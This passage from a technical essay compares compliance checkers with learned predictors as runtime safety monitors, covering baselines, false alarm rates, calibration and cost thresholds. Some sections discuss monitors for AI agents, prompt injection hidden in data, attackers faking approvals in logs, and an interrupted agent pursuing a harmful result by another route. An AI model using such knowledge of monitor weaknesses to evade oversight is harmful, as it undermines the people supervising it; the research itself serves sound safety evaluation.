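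A simple rule would have had the best chance on the highway, which is also where SMARLA did worst. The obvious candidate is time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The simulator can calculate this, and its documentation, published by the Farama Foundation, lists it as a type of observation that an agent can receive. In the documentation's example, a car 25 metres ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second. The predicted time to collision is infinite if the agent's car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 5 seconds at 20 and 2.5 seconds at 25. A rule with a threshold of 3 seconds would raise an alarm only at the highest of the three speeds.

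This rule would produce false alarms whenever the agent came up fast behind a slower car and then changed lanes. It would also miss a car that cut in at the last moment. But SMARLA missed up to 19 of 59 crashes, and about half of its alarms were false, so the rule could compete without being very good. In the highway run that the researchers describe in detail, SMARLA's probability began to rise at step 12, as the car approached a slower vehicle at high speed, and crossed 50% at step 14. Time to collision would have been falling over the same steps.

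Connecting a margin monitor to such tasks is not difficult either. *RLRom* (Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, 2025) presents a tool that calculates margins while a reinforcement learning agent runs. The tool works with a later version of the software library that Zolfagharian and colleagues used to train their agents. At each step, it passes the new observation to a monitor, which updates the margin of every rule. The main demonstration uses the same highway simulator and a rule about keeping a good distance. The paper also gives a formula for Cart-Pole that requires the pole to stay up for 100 steps in a row.

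Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues built the tool for testing and training agents and did not measure how long before a crash a margin alarm would sound. Their paper shows only that such a comparison is practical. The tool appeared too late for the SMARLA study, but software for calculating margins during a run had existed since at least 2020.

A checker with a model could have done even better on two of the tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, by catching every violation with no false alarms. The standard versions of both have a random starting point but no randomness afterwards, and Zolfagharian and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. The first state therefore determines how the run ends. A checker could copy that state into a second simulation, let the agent finish the run there, and report any violation before the real run's first step.

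No engineer could do this with a real cart, because no simulation of a real cart is exact. But the comparison makes SMARLA's results on these two tasks less impressive. The monitor had to recognise from the agent's Q-values which of two fixed endings a run was heading for, without forecasting any chance events. It did so after about 41 steps on Cart-Pole and 21 on Mountain-Car. Only the highway task tests whether it can predict outcomes that depend on chance.

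Zolfagharian and colleagues were therefore right to leave out plain verdicts, and they had practical grounds for leaving out the two cited tools. But they should have included a margin alarm or a time-to-collision rule. Their results show that SMARLA can warn early on these tasks, but without such a baseline they don't show that a learned monitor does this better than a few lines of code. The comparison might have strengthened their case, especially on Cart-Pole.

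### Later work on similar monitors

Nobody appears to have made this comparison since. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) cites SMARLA among other work on learning monitors but does not test against it. Its method makes the two kinds of monitor look less distinct than the SMARLA paper suggests.

In their example, a car drives on a road with icy patches. Its sensor recognises a dry road but gives the reading "icy" both on ice and when the car has slid off the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 59%. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever this probability is above 25%. For sequences of up to three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row raises exactly the same alarms as this probability threshold. Yet while the car is driving, the automaton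 works like a compliance checker, with one table lookup per reading and no calculation of probabilities.

Van der Maas and Junges find such automata by having a learning program propose one, then searching exhaustively for a sequence of readings on which it is wrong. The program uses each error to improve its next proposal, until the search proves that no errors remain. When they replaced the exhaustive search with tests on random sequences, the final monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. The proof requires an accurate probabilistic model of the system, which SMARLA doesn't need, and covers only sequences up to a fixed length.

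Lionel Briand, one of SMARLA's developers, has since worked on a monitor that forecasts how a safety metric will develop and how uncertain the forecast is. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025) describe it in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. The monitor bases its forecasts on the learned component's outputs and the scenario in which the component operates. They compared four forecasting models on an aviation task and a driving task, over several horizons. A neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately on both tasks.

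## When is each monitor a fair baseline for the other?

Two monitors of different kinds may check for different failures, receive different data, produce verdicts at different times or trigger different responses. When one serves as the baseline for the other, any of these differences can cause a gap in the results that has little to do with which monitor is better.

### Four conditions for a fair comparison

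Both monitors should address the same safety property. Suppose a checker for a cart balancing a pole enforces both the 12-degree limit on the pole's angle and the 2.4-unit limit on the cart's distance from the centre, but the predictor was trained only on the distance limit. If the pole falls while the cart is near the centre of the track, the checker reports a violation and the predictor does not. Whether this is a false alarm by the checker or a miss by the predictor depends only on which monitor's definition of a violation the researchers use for scoring.

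*CaMeLoT* (2026) contains one experiment that does not meet this condition and one that nearly does. It extends CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. CaMeL checks each of the agent's actions as it happens, while CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against rules in temporal logic before the agent starts. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting human approval before isolating a computer, and for each rule, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. But the simplified CaMeL tracked only whether data came from an untrusted source, and only one of the seven rules was about that. The researchers expected this result, which reflects the kinds of rule each system can express rather than how well each detects violations.

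In the other experiment, CaMeLoT had rules that copied CaMeL's own policies as closely as possible, and both systems ran on 97 tasks, such as banking and booking travel. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the remaining 75 tasks.

The second condition is that both systems have the same observations, and most of the 16 disagreements arose because they did not. CaMeL can block an action because of who has access to a file at that moment, which can't be determined when the plan is checked in advance. Systems with different observations can still be compared, but researchers have to state the difference because it changes the conclusion. If a margin alarm that uses the cart's exact position beats a predictor that uses only the agent's reward estimates, position may be the better signal. Training a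 second predictor on positions would show whether the method or the data made the difference.

Recorded test data may also lack information a checker needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. If the recorded runs contain no approvals, a checker for this rule flags every irreversible action, and a search for words such as "delete" might work as well. Formal rules can distinguish more cases when the log shows how events are related and when they happened. But the paper warns that the verdict then depends on parts of the log that an attacker may be able to write, for instance by faking an approval.

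The third condition is that both monitors give their verdicts at the same point in the run. A monitor that evaluates a complete run has more evidence than one that gives a verdict halfway through. It also gives only one verdict, whereas a per-step monitor can raise a false alarm at every step. If a per-step monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of safe ten-step runs.

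Prediction horizons cause a similar problem. In the drone tests by Yoon and colleagues, each of the 30 monitors predicted a fixed number of steps ahead, and an alarm counted as correct only if the drone was outside its permitted area exactly that many steps later. A margin alarm has no horizon, so to compare it with one of these monitors, researchers would have to choose a period in which a violation counts as confirming an alarm, and use the same period for both.

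Finally, both monitors' outputs should be used in the same way. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that predicts risky outcomes and replaces the risky action with a safe one, as an alternative to guardrails that flag an action and block it. In simulated driving and e-commerce, it steered AI agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without hurting their performance. If it prevents more collisions than a blocking guardrail, the reason may be the prediction or the replacement action. In a moving car, braking helps more than refusing to act. To test the prediction alone, researchers could attach the same replacement action to the blocking guardrail.

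### Four checkers to set against a predictor

A compliance checker can serve as a baseline for a predictor in several ways, and the invented cart run shows how much they differ. The cart was 1.0, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.5 units from the centre at steps 1 to 4, and the limit was 2.4. Suppose it had moved 0.5 units just before step 1, and that the motor can change the distance covered by at most 0.2 units from one step to the next.

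| Baseline | First alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | step 4 | none |
| Margin alarm, threshold 0.5 units | step 3 | 1 step |
| Time to violation, threshold 2 steps | step 2 | 2 steps |
| Reachability: can the cart no longer stop in time? | step 3 | 1 step |
| Reachability: could the cart be outside within 2 steps? | step 1 | 3 steps |

The exact checker is a reference for evaluating a predictor rather than a competitor, as it would have been for SMARLA. No predictor can be more accurate than the checker, and any predictor that warns before a violation has a longer lead time.

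Comparing the predictor with a margin alarm tests whether it does more than detect that the system is near its limit. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier drone monitor that implements such an alarm by shrinking the permitted area.

A time-to-violation rule also takes speed into account, and assumes that it stays the same. At step 2, the cart has 0.8 units left and has just moved 0.6, so the rule gives about 1.3 steps until it reaches the limit. A predictor that beats this rule has therefore learned something beyond position and speed, such as when the agent tends to turn back.

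The worst-case reachability test uses the limits of what the system can do. One version checks whether the violation is still avoidable. If the cart brakes as hard as possible from step 2, it moves another 0.4 and then 0.2 units and stops at 2.2, inside the limit. From step 3, it moves 0.3 and then 0.1 units and stops at 2.5, outside it. An alarm at step 3 has a lead time of one step but comes too late to prevent the violation. This baseline can therefore test a claim that warnings arrive early enough to act on.

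The other version checks whether a violation is possible within the horizon. From step 1, the cart could speed up and move 0.7 and then 0.9 units, reaching 2.6 by step 3, so the alarm goes off immediately. If the motor's limits are correct, this check never misses a violation within its horizon, but it raises many alarms in runs where the cart would have turned back. Comparing a predictor with this check can show whether the predictor avoids those false alarms without missing violations.

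Reachability tests can give a probability instead of a yes or no. Yoon and colleagues show how their monitor can calculate the highest probability it can guarantee of staying in the permitted area, assuming the best possible steering. This gives researchers a measure of risk that they can compare with a learned one at several thresholds.

Researchers who claim that a monitor gives early warning should compare it with a margin alarm, a time-to-violation rule or a reachability test. They should set the thresholds on separate runs and aim for equal false alarm rates, because any of these monitors can warn earlier by raising more alarms.

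### What a claim about probabilities needs

A test of whether a predicted probability is correct needs another probability forecast as its baseline, not one of these alarms. The simplest such forecast is the base rate, the share of earlier runs that ended in a violation.

The base rate can be a surprisingly strong baseline. In the SMARLA study, 9.8% of the Cart-Pole training runs and 9.9% of the test runs broke the limit. A program that output 9.8% at the start of every test run would be almost perfectly calibrated, although it couldn't tell a dangerous run from a safe one. A useful predictor has to be calibrated and give different probabilities to runs that end differently. Scoring rules can measure both together.

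The base rate also has to match the predictor's horizon and the stage of the run. For a prediction at step 100 about the next ten steps, the right base rate is the share of runs still safe at step 100 that break the limit by step 110.

A stronger baseline is a table that gives the probability of a violation for each margin, based on how often violations followed that margin in recorded runs. In the invented Markov chain, for example, a cart at the edge has a 20% chance of a violation at the next step. Building the table requires no machine learning. If a trained predictor does no better than the table at a given horizon, its extra inputs don't improve its predictions there.

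### When the checker cannot see everything

A checker's verdict depends on how complete and accurate its log is, so a claim that a checker works with hidden or noisy data needs a probabilistic monitor as a baseline. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues compared the two in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011), though they were promoting the probabilistic monitor. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes their paper as one of the oldest on runtime verification with incomplete observations. Monitoring slows a program down, and engineers can limit the delay by switching it off for short periods. This leaves gaps in the log, so the monitor has to estimate the probability that the run satisfied the property. Unlike SMARLA's forecasts, this estimate can concern events that have already happened.

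The paper's case study simulates a Mars rover that receives commands for its instruments. Every command must lead to a success report, with no failure report in between. Suppose the log shows a command and its dispatch to the instrument, followed by one hidden event. A checker that ignores the gap finds no success report and flags a violation at the end of the log. In an example model from the paper, the next event after a dispatch is a report from the instrument with probability 0.93, and 97% of reports are successes. The probability that the hidden event was a success report is therefore 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%.

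The full method applies the product construction to a hidden Markov model of the rover, as Prevent does for its predictions. At a gap, the monitor weights each event that might have occurred by its probability.

Stoller and colleagues generated 200 logs of 200 commands each. About half of the logs satisfied the rule, and in the others about 30% of the commands broke it. They learned the model's probabilities from half of the logs and tested the method on the rest, with 47% of the events hidden. To measure inaccuracy, they grouped the cases by estimated probability, compared each group's average estimate with the share that actually satisfied the rule, and averaged the differences. The average difference was 0.02 for their method and 0.31 for a checker that ignored the gaps.

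The two monitors tested the same rule on the same incomplete logs, but the researchers' method had more information. It used a model learned from complete logs and had the location of every gap. The researchers also gave it the command that each hidden event belonged to, which they acknowledge a real monitor would usually not have.

The inaccuracy measure also gives a good score to any calibrated forecast. A program that always output the overall share of satisfied cases would put every case in one group and have an inaccuracy close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring gaps produces badly wrong verdicts, but not how well the method separates good runs from bad ones. Such a constant forecast would have been a useful second baseline. So would a checker that outputs "undecided" whenever a hidden event could change the verdict, since it reports no false violations and needs no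 model.

The method also takes a lot of computing, even though its purpose is to reduce the overhead of monitoring. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), a follow-up, attributes the heavy computation to repeated matrix multiplications, especially when the log has long sequences of gaps.

A later design, Adaptive Runtime Verification, uses the two kinds of monitor together. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues describe it on a page also titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*. A probabilistic model estimates how likely each monitored item is to break its rule soon, and the system uses these estimates to decide which items to observe more closely. Comparing the predictor with the checker would make little sense here because they do different jobs. A fair baseline would be the same checker with the same total monitoring spread evenly over all items.

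### When a rule needs interpretation

Even a complete log doesn't help if nobody can say exactly what the rule means. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), formal methods work well when a safety requirement has a precise specification, but the rules for safe dialogue with a language model don't have one. Whether an answer is "harmful" or a question "suspicious" depends on interpretation, so a model usually has to judge it.

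TemporalGuard (Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled) monitors conversations with language models and combines both approaches. It treats the conversation as a trace and translates each message into statements that are true or false (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). It then checks rules about the conversation so far, written in a temporal logic that refers only to the past.

Suppose a bank's chatbot must not reveal account details until the customer has proved their identity. A monitor can check the order of these two events exactly, but it can make mistakes when recognising them in ordinary language. If a model labels 95% of messages correctly and its errors are independent, it labels every message in a 20-message conversation correctly only about 36% of the time. Many of these errors won't affect the verdict, but mistaking a customer's promise to send identification for proof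 would make it wrong, even if the logic is applied correctly.

A language model that reads the same conversation and judges directly whether the chatbot broke the rule would therefore be a fair baseline for a monitor like TemporalGuard. It should be the same model that labels the messages for the monitor, and it should judge after each message, as the monitor does. Human reviewers would need to supply the correct answers. Any difference in accuracy between the two would then show what the temporal logic adds. The test also needs rules about order or repetition, because checking a rule about a single message, such as a ban on insults, doesn't require keeping track of earlier messages.

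*CaMeLoT* indicates how often translation from ordinary language goes wrong. In its test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, read the users' requests for the 97 tasks and listed the actions each required. The list was exactly right for 85 tasks, or 88%. Every rule the model proposed was well formed, so checking the rules' grammar would not have caught the errors in the other 12.

### When both monitors are there to prevent harm

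Researchers can compare checkers and predictors directly, despite their different outputs, by measuring the harm that remains with each monitor in use. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates developers' rules into logic and restricts what the language model can generate so that its actions comply. On several benchmarks, it reached 100% compliance and no harm, and agents completed at least as many tasks as with existing guardrails. A checker should achieve full compliance with its own rules. Harm and completed tasks are fairer measures because a predictor could do well on them too.

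In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to decide before each of an agent's actions whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The model also gives a risk score. For training, they marked three steps in each unsafe run: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that breaks the policy, and the last at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The model is penalized for intervening before the first step. Between the first and the second, asking is rewarded more than stopping. At the last preventable step, only stopping is rewarded. If an agent may read personal data but must not send it to an outsider, the model should let the agent read the data but stop it from sending the message.

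The researchers tested two sizes of StepSafe on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The baselines were general-purpose language models and eight existing safety monitors, some of which judge text, some complete runs and some individual steps. This table shows a selection. "Missed" is the share of unsafe runs with no intervention by the last preventable step, and "flagged" is the share of safe runs with at least one intervention. The index is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points, and it also counts late interventions as detections.

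| Monitor | Missed | Flagged | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard (judges steps) | 32.7% | 21.5% | 46.2 |
| AgentDoG (judges runs) | 8.2% | 58.7% | 34.8 |
| ShieldAgent (judges runs) | 4.7% | 65.3% | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (judges text) | 47.0% | 19.1% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (general model) | 22.2% | 11.5% | 64.0 |
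| GPT-5.6 Sol (general model) | 18.0% | 17.5% | 66.6 |

ShieldAgent missed the fewest harms, but it flagged almost two thirds of the safe runs. A program that stopped every agent at its first action would miss no harms but have an index of zero, so a low miss rate alone is weak evidence of good timing. StepSafe had the best balance among the open models, though the two strongest general models did better without task-specific training.

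The comparison only partly meets the four conditions. All the monitors evaluated the same recorded runs, and the researchers counted each monitor's interventions the same way. But each published monitor used its own prompt and categories, so its definition of "unsafe" could differ from StepSafe's. Llama Guard checks whether text is harmful, and an email containing customer records can look harmless. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were designed for complete runs, which may partly explain why they flagged so many unfinished ones.

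A comparison between stages of StepSafe's own training is fairer, because the starting model and the inputs stay the same. The untrained smaller model had an index of 28.5. Ordinary training on the annotated examples raised it to 46.2, the same as StepGuard's. Rewarding each decision according to its timing raised the index to 51.9 and reduced missed harms from 35% to 27%, but also raised the share of safe runs it flagged from 18% to 21%. A last step, training the model using its own false alarms, raised the index to 53.0. Most of the improvement came from the annotated examples, but the timing rewards also helped.

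The smaller version intervened at the last preventable step or one action before it in 59% of unsafe runs, and earlier in about 20%. These figures depend on whether the researchers marked the right step. Gu and colleagues report, as evidence that they did, that a score based on the marked steps correlates almost perfectly with the index, which uses only the benchmarks' own safe and unsafe labels. But both scores include the same false alarms and mostly the same detections, so they would probably correlate strongly even if many of the marked steps were wrong.

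All the baselines rely on language models, and none enforces rules written in advance, unlike AgentSpec by Wang and colleagues. A rule such as "ask before sending personal data to anyone outside the company" would be a fair baseline because it also acts before the harm and triggers the same kind of intervention. Comparing against it would show how much the learned timing adds to a simple check of the next action. A live test would also be needed, because the recorded runs can't show whether an interrupted agent would try to reach the same harmful result another way.

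### Matching the baseline to the claim

A predictor is an unfair baseline when the task is to establish that someone broke a rule, as in an audit for unauthorised transactions above $10,000. If a calibrated predictor gives each of 100 transactions a 0.9 probability of being unauthorised, and the auditor treats them all as violations, about ten of the accusations will be false. If the log has gaps, a probability can help the auditor decide what to investigate first, but it can't replace the missing entries.

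| Claim | Suitable baseline | Unsuitable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor warns early | Margin alarm or time-to-violation rule with an equal false alarm rate | Exact checker |
| Its warnings leave time to act | Reachability test for whether the violation is still avoidable | Monitor that judges complete runs |
| Its probabilities are correct and useful | Base rate for the same horizon, or violation frequency at each margin | Verdict or raw margin |
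| The checker copes with missing or noisy data | State estimation, or a checker that allows "undecided" | Checker with the complete log, except as the source of correct answers |
| The checker can apply a rule that needs interpretation | Language model that judges the same messages directly | Exact checker for a different, simpler rule |
| The monitor prevents harm at an acceptable cost | Checker or predictor that triggers the same response | Monitor that only records violations |
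| Someone broke a rule | Another exact checker, or a manual review of the log | Violation predictor |

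## How should alarms and probabilities be scored?

A monitor's lead time means little without its false alarm rate. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run catches every violation with the longest possible lead time, but it is useless because its alarms don't depend on anything the system does. A fair test therefore compares monitors at the same false alarm rate.

### Matching false alarm rates

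An engineer can set any monitor with a numerical output to a chosen false alarm rate:

1. Run the monitor on recorded safe runs.
2. Note each run's most alarming output, which is the highest probability for a predictor and the smallest margin for a margin alarm.
3. Choose a threshold that the desired share of these values crosses.
4. Keep the threshold fixed and measure the detection rate and lead time on new runs.

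The units don't matter, because the method uses only the order of the outputs. Suppose that in ten safe cart runs, the three smallest margins were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 units, and the three highest predicted probabilities were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The next table applies the resulting thresholds to the invented unsafe run, with margins of 1.4, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.

| False alarm rate | Margin threshold | Lead time | Probability threshold | Lead time |
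|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 units | 1 step | 0.6 | 1 step |
| 20% | 0.6 units | 1 step | 0.35 | 2 steps |

At a rate of 10%, the predictor warns no earlier than the subtraction does, but at 20% it warns one step earlier. A proper comparison would vary each threshold over its whole range and use many unsafe runs. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a random unsafe run gets a more alarming score than a random safe one. The AUC includes false alarm rates that no operator would accept, so the left end of the curve, where false alarms are rare, usually matters more.

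Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, compared monitors for language-model agents after setting each monitor's threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The monitors predicted failed tasks rather than broken safety rules, as in most of the agent and robot studies below. For WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the researchers had 136 successful runs. They took each run's highest score and set the threshold just above the 124th lowest of these, so the other 12 runs triggered an alarm.

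A standard anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run's length, or one to three steps in a 30-step run. PrefixGuard's own predictor had an average lead of 15% to 39% and detected 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Ranking by detection rate alone would have put the anomaly detector first on those three benchmarks.

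The predictor's target false alarm rate was 10%, but its measured rate on new runs ranged from about 7% to 13%. On τ²-Bench, the rate was above 10% at every horizon. The method meets its target only on average over possible calibration sets, and all the horizons shared one set. Researchers should therefore report both the target rate and the rate measured on test runs.

### Steps, runs and the length of a run

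A false alarm rate per step looks much smaller than the same monitor's rate per run. Suppose a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each of 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep this chance at 5%, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.026% per step.

Successive steps usually resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few runs and the rate per run is lower than 18%. It could be as low as 0.1%, if the affected runs trigger a false alarm at every step, and it can't exceed 200 × 0.1% = 20%. This range is so wide that researchers have to count the affected runs directly. For a system that never finishes a run, a rate per hour is clearer. A factory monitor that takes ten readings a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them produces 36 false alarms an hour.

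Setting the threshold on each run's most alarming output, as above, controls the false alarm rate per run. Some robot monitors have a mathematical bound on this rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which limits the chance of flagging a successful run at any step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has a similar bound, but it holds only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) bounds the chance of any false alarm over a whole horizon. In tests on two systems, its two versions had false alarm rates of at most 11.4% and 3.5%, both below the permitted level.

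Counting runs can still mislead if failed runs last longer than successful ones. In many robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. An alarm that reads no sensors and goes off at a fixed late step will then catch the failures and flag few successes, because most successful runs have already ended. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared such a timed alarm with FIPER. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the timed alarm caught all the failures and flagged about 6% of the successes, while FIPER caught 98% of the failures and flagged 56% of the successes.

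Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in 816 new simulated runs of another robot control model. They averaged the share of failures the clock detected and the share of successful runs it left unflagged. When every run lasted equally long, the clock scored 50%, no better than chance. When successful runs stopped early, it scored 96.5%. They recommend including a clock as a baseline and comparing monitors at fixed times, using only the runs still in progress. A quarter of the way through the block-pushing task, FIPER scored 53% on the same measure, close to chance. FIPER did better on some other tasks, and the clock never clearly beat it on a measure that rewards early detection.

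In Cart-Pole, the effect is reversed. Crossing the limit ends the run, so safe runs last longer and have more steps in which to trigger a false alarm.

Differences in task difficulty can also make scores misleading. A predictor for coding agents may score well by identifying which software issues are hard, without detecting anything about how the current attempt is going. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring how well a predictor separates successful from failed attempts at the same issue.

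### When violations are rare

A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms when unsafe runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs, it raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 unsafe runs and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The alarm precision is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9%.

The same monitor looks very different in a test with more unsafe runs:

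| Share of unsafe runs | Alarm precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Researchers often collect extra unsafe runs to get enough violations to study. In the WebArena data used for PrefixGuard, 78% of runs failed. Alarm precision measured on such data doesn't apply to a system that rarely fails. The detection rate and the false alarm rate carry over better, provided that safe and unsafe runs each look the same as in the test. An engineer can combine these rates with the system's expected share of unsafe runs to estimate the alarm's precision there.

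If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that a monitor's rate is this low takes a lot of data. Even if it raises no alarm in 3,000 independent safe runs, its true rate could still be about 0.1%, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance of raising none. The SMARLA tests had about 900 safe runs per task, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 5% but not 0.1% from 0.3%.

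### Testing whether the probabilities are right

An alarm test uses only the order of a monitor's outputs, so halving both a predictor's probabilities and its threshold would leave every alarm unchanged. Researchers test calibration to find out whether violations occur about 20% of the time when the predictor gives a probability of 20%.

A reliability diagram is the usual tool for checking calibration. It groups predictions of similar size and plots each group's average prediction against the share of its cases that ended in a violation. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. If violations followed only 5% of the predictions near 20%, that group's point lies below the diagonal and the predictor overstates the risk. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

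A constant forecast of the base rate can have a calibration error of almost zero, so researchers also need a score that rewards telling cases apart. The Brier score is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose that two of ten cart runs end in a violation, and that a predictor finds four runs risky, including both of those:

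| Forecast | Four risky-looking runs | Six other runs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Calibrated predictor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Overconfident predictor | 0.9 | 0 | 0.164 |

For the overconfident predictor, the two violations each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the two safe runs to which it also assigned 0.9 each contribute 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1.64, or 0.164 when divided by ten. This predictor ranks the runs in the same order as the calibrated one and would raise the same alarms at a threshold of 0.4, but its probabilities score worse than forecasting the base rate for every run.

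*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, here 0.16. Discrimination is how much a predictor improves its score by telling cases apart, which is 0.06 for both predictors. Miscalibration is 0 for the calibrated predictor and 0.064 for the overconfident one. A predictor beats the base-rate forecast only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration.

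A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, a constant forecast of 0.1% scores about 0.001, which looks excellent even though the forecast can't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

Cleaveland and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination for their water-tank monitors. They simulated 500 runs of 50 steps each, and 74 of the runs were unsafe. The horizon was again ten steps.

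| Information the monitor used | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated water level | 0.0157 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Whole belief | 0.0025 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True water level | 0.0129 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The monitor that used the whole belief was the best calibrated, even better than the one given the true water level, which was too cautious because the underlying model overstates the danger by design. All three calibration errors are small, at most 1.6 percentage points.

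The study does not include a base-rate forecast, but its score can be roughly estimated. Each of the 74 unsafe runs has only about ten steps that fall less than ten steps before a violation, so about 3% to 4% of all predictions were made at such steps. Always forecasting that share would give a Brier score of about 0.03 to 0.04. The monitors' scores of 0.027 to 0.029 may therefore be only a small improvement, although their AUCs show that they distinguished dangerous steps from safe ones.

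Recalibration can help when a predictor ranks cases well but gives inaccurate probabilities. It replaces each output with the frequency of violations that followed similar outputs in separate data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) recalibrates monitors that predict from camera images whether a vehicle or a cart will stay safe. For a simulated racing car and a prediction horizon of 60 images, this reduced one predictor's calibration error from 7.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

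The paper's Brier scores are harder to trust. For the cart and a horizon of 30 images, the same predictor has a calibration error of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19 before recalibration. But a calibration error of 0.74 implies a Brier score of at least 0.74², or about 0.55, so the two figures can't come from the same forecasts.

### From costs to an alarm threshold

A calibrated probability lets an engineer calculate the alarm threshold from costs. Let p be the probability of a violation if nobody intervenes, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a violation without an alarm. Assume that an alarm always prevents the violation and that a justified alarm costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

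- with an alarm: (1 − p) × C_false
- without an alarm: p × C_miss

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lower expected cost. Here, that means raising the alarm when p × C_miss is at least (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If stopping the cart needlessly costs $10 and a crash costs $190, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. Low alarm precision is therefore not always a fault. Even if 19 of 20 alarms are false, the monitor breaks even, because preventing one crash saves as much as 19 needless stops cost.

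The formula fails if the probabilities are wrong. A predictor that outputs 5% when the true risk is 0.5% would stop the cart at a tenth of the risk that justifies stopping. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated and is the only information available, the same threshold gives the lowest expected cost, even if the score doesn't equal the true risk of each run.

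A margin is not a probability, so it has no such formula. An engineer can try many margin thresholds on recorded runs, add up the penalties for false alarms and misses at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This also works for an uncalibrated predictor. The recorded runs must contain violations about as often as real use does, or the engineer must reweight them. The engineer must also repeat the search when the penalties change, whereas with a calibrated probability they only recalculate the threshold.

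The costs also determine which part of a Brier score matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend showing a forecast's average loss at every threshold in a Murphy diagram, alongside a reliability diagram and a ROC curve. The area under the Murphy curve equals the Brier score, so the score combines all possible cost ratios. If a crash costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, only the loss at the 5% threshold matters, and the predictor with the better Brier score may have the higher loss there.

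The cost formula also treats each alarm as a one-time decision by the operator. If the cart can still stop safely one step later, waiting may be better, because the next observation could show that the cart is turning back.

### When acting on an alarm does not help

The assumption that an alarm prevents the violation is often false. If an alarm prevents it only with probability r, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss). With r = 0.5, the cart's threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%.

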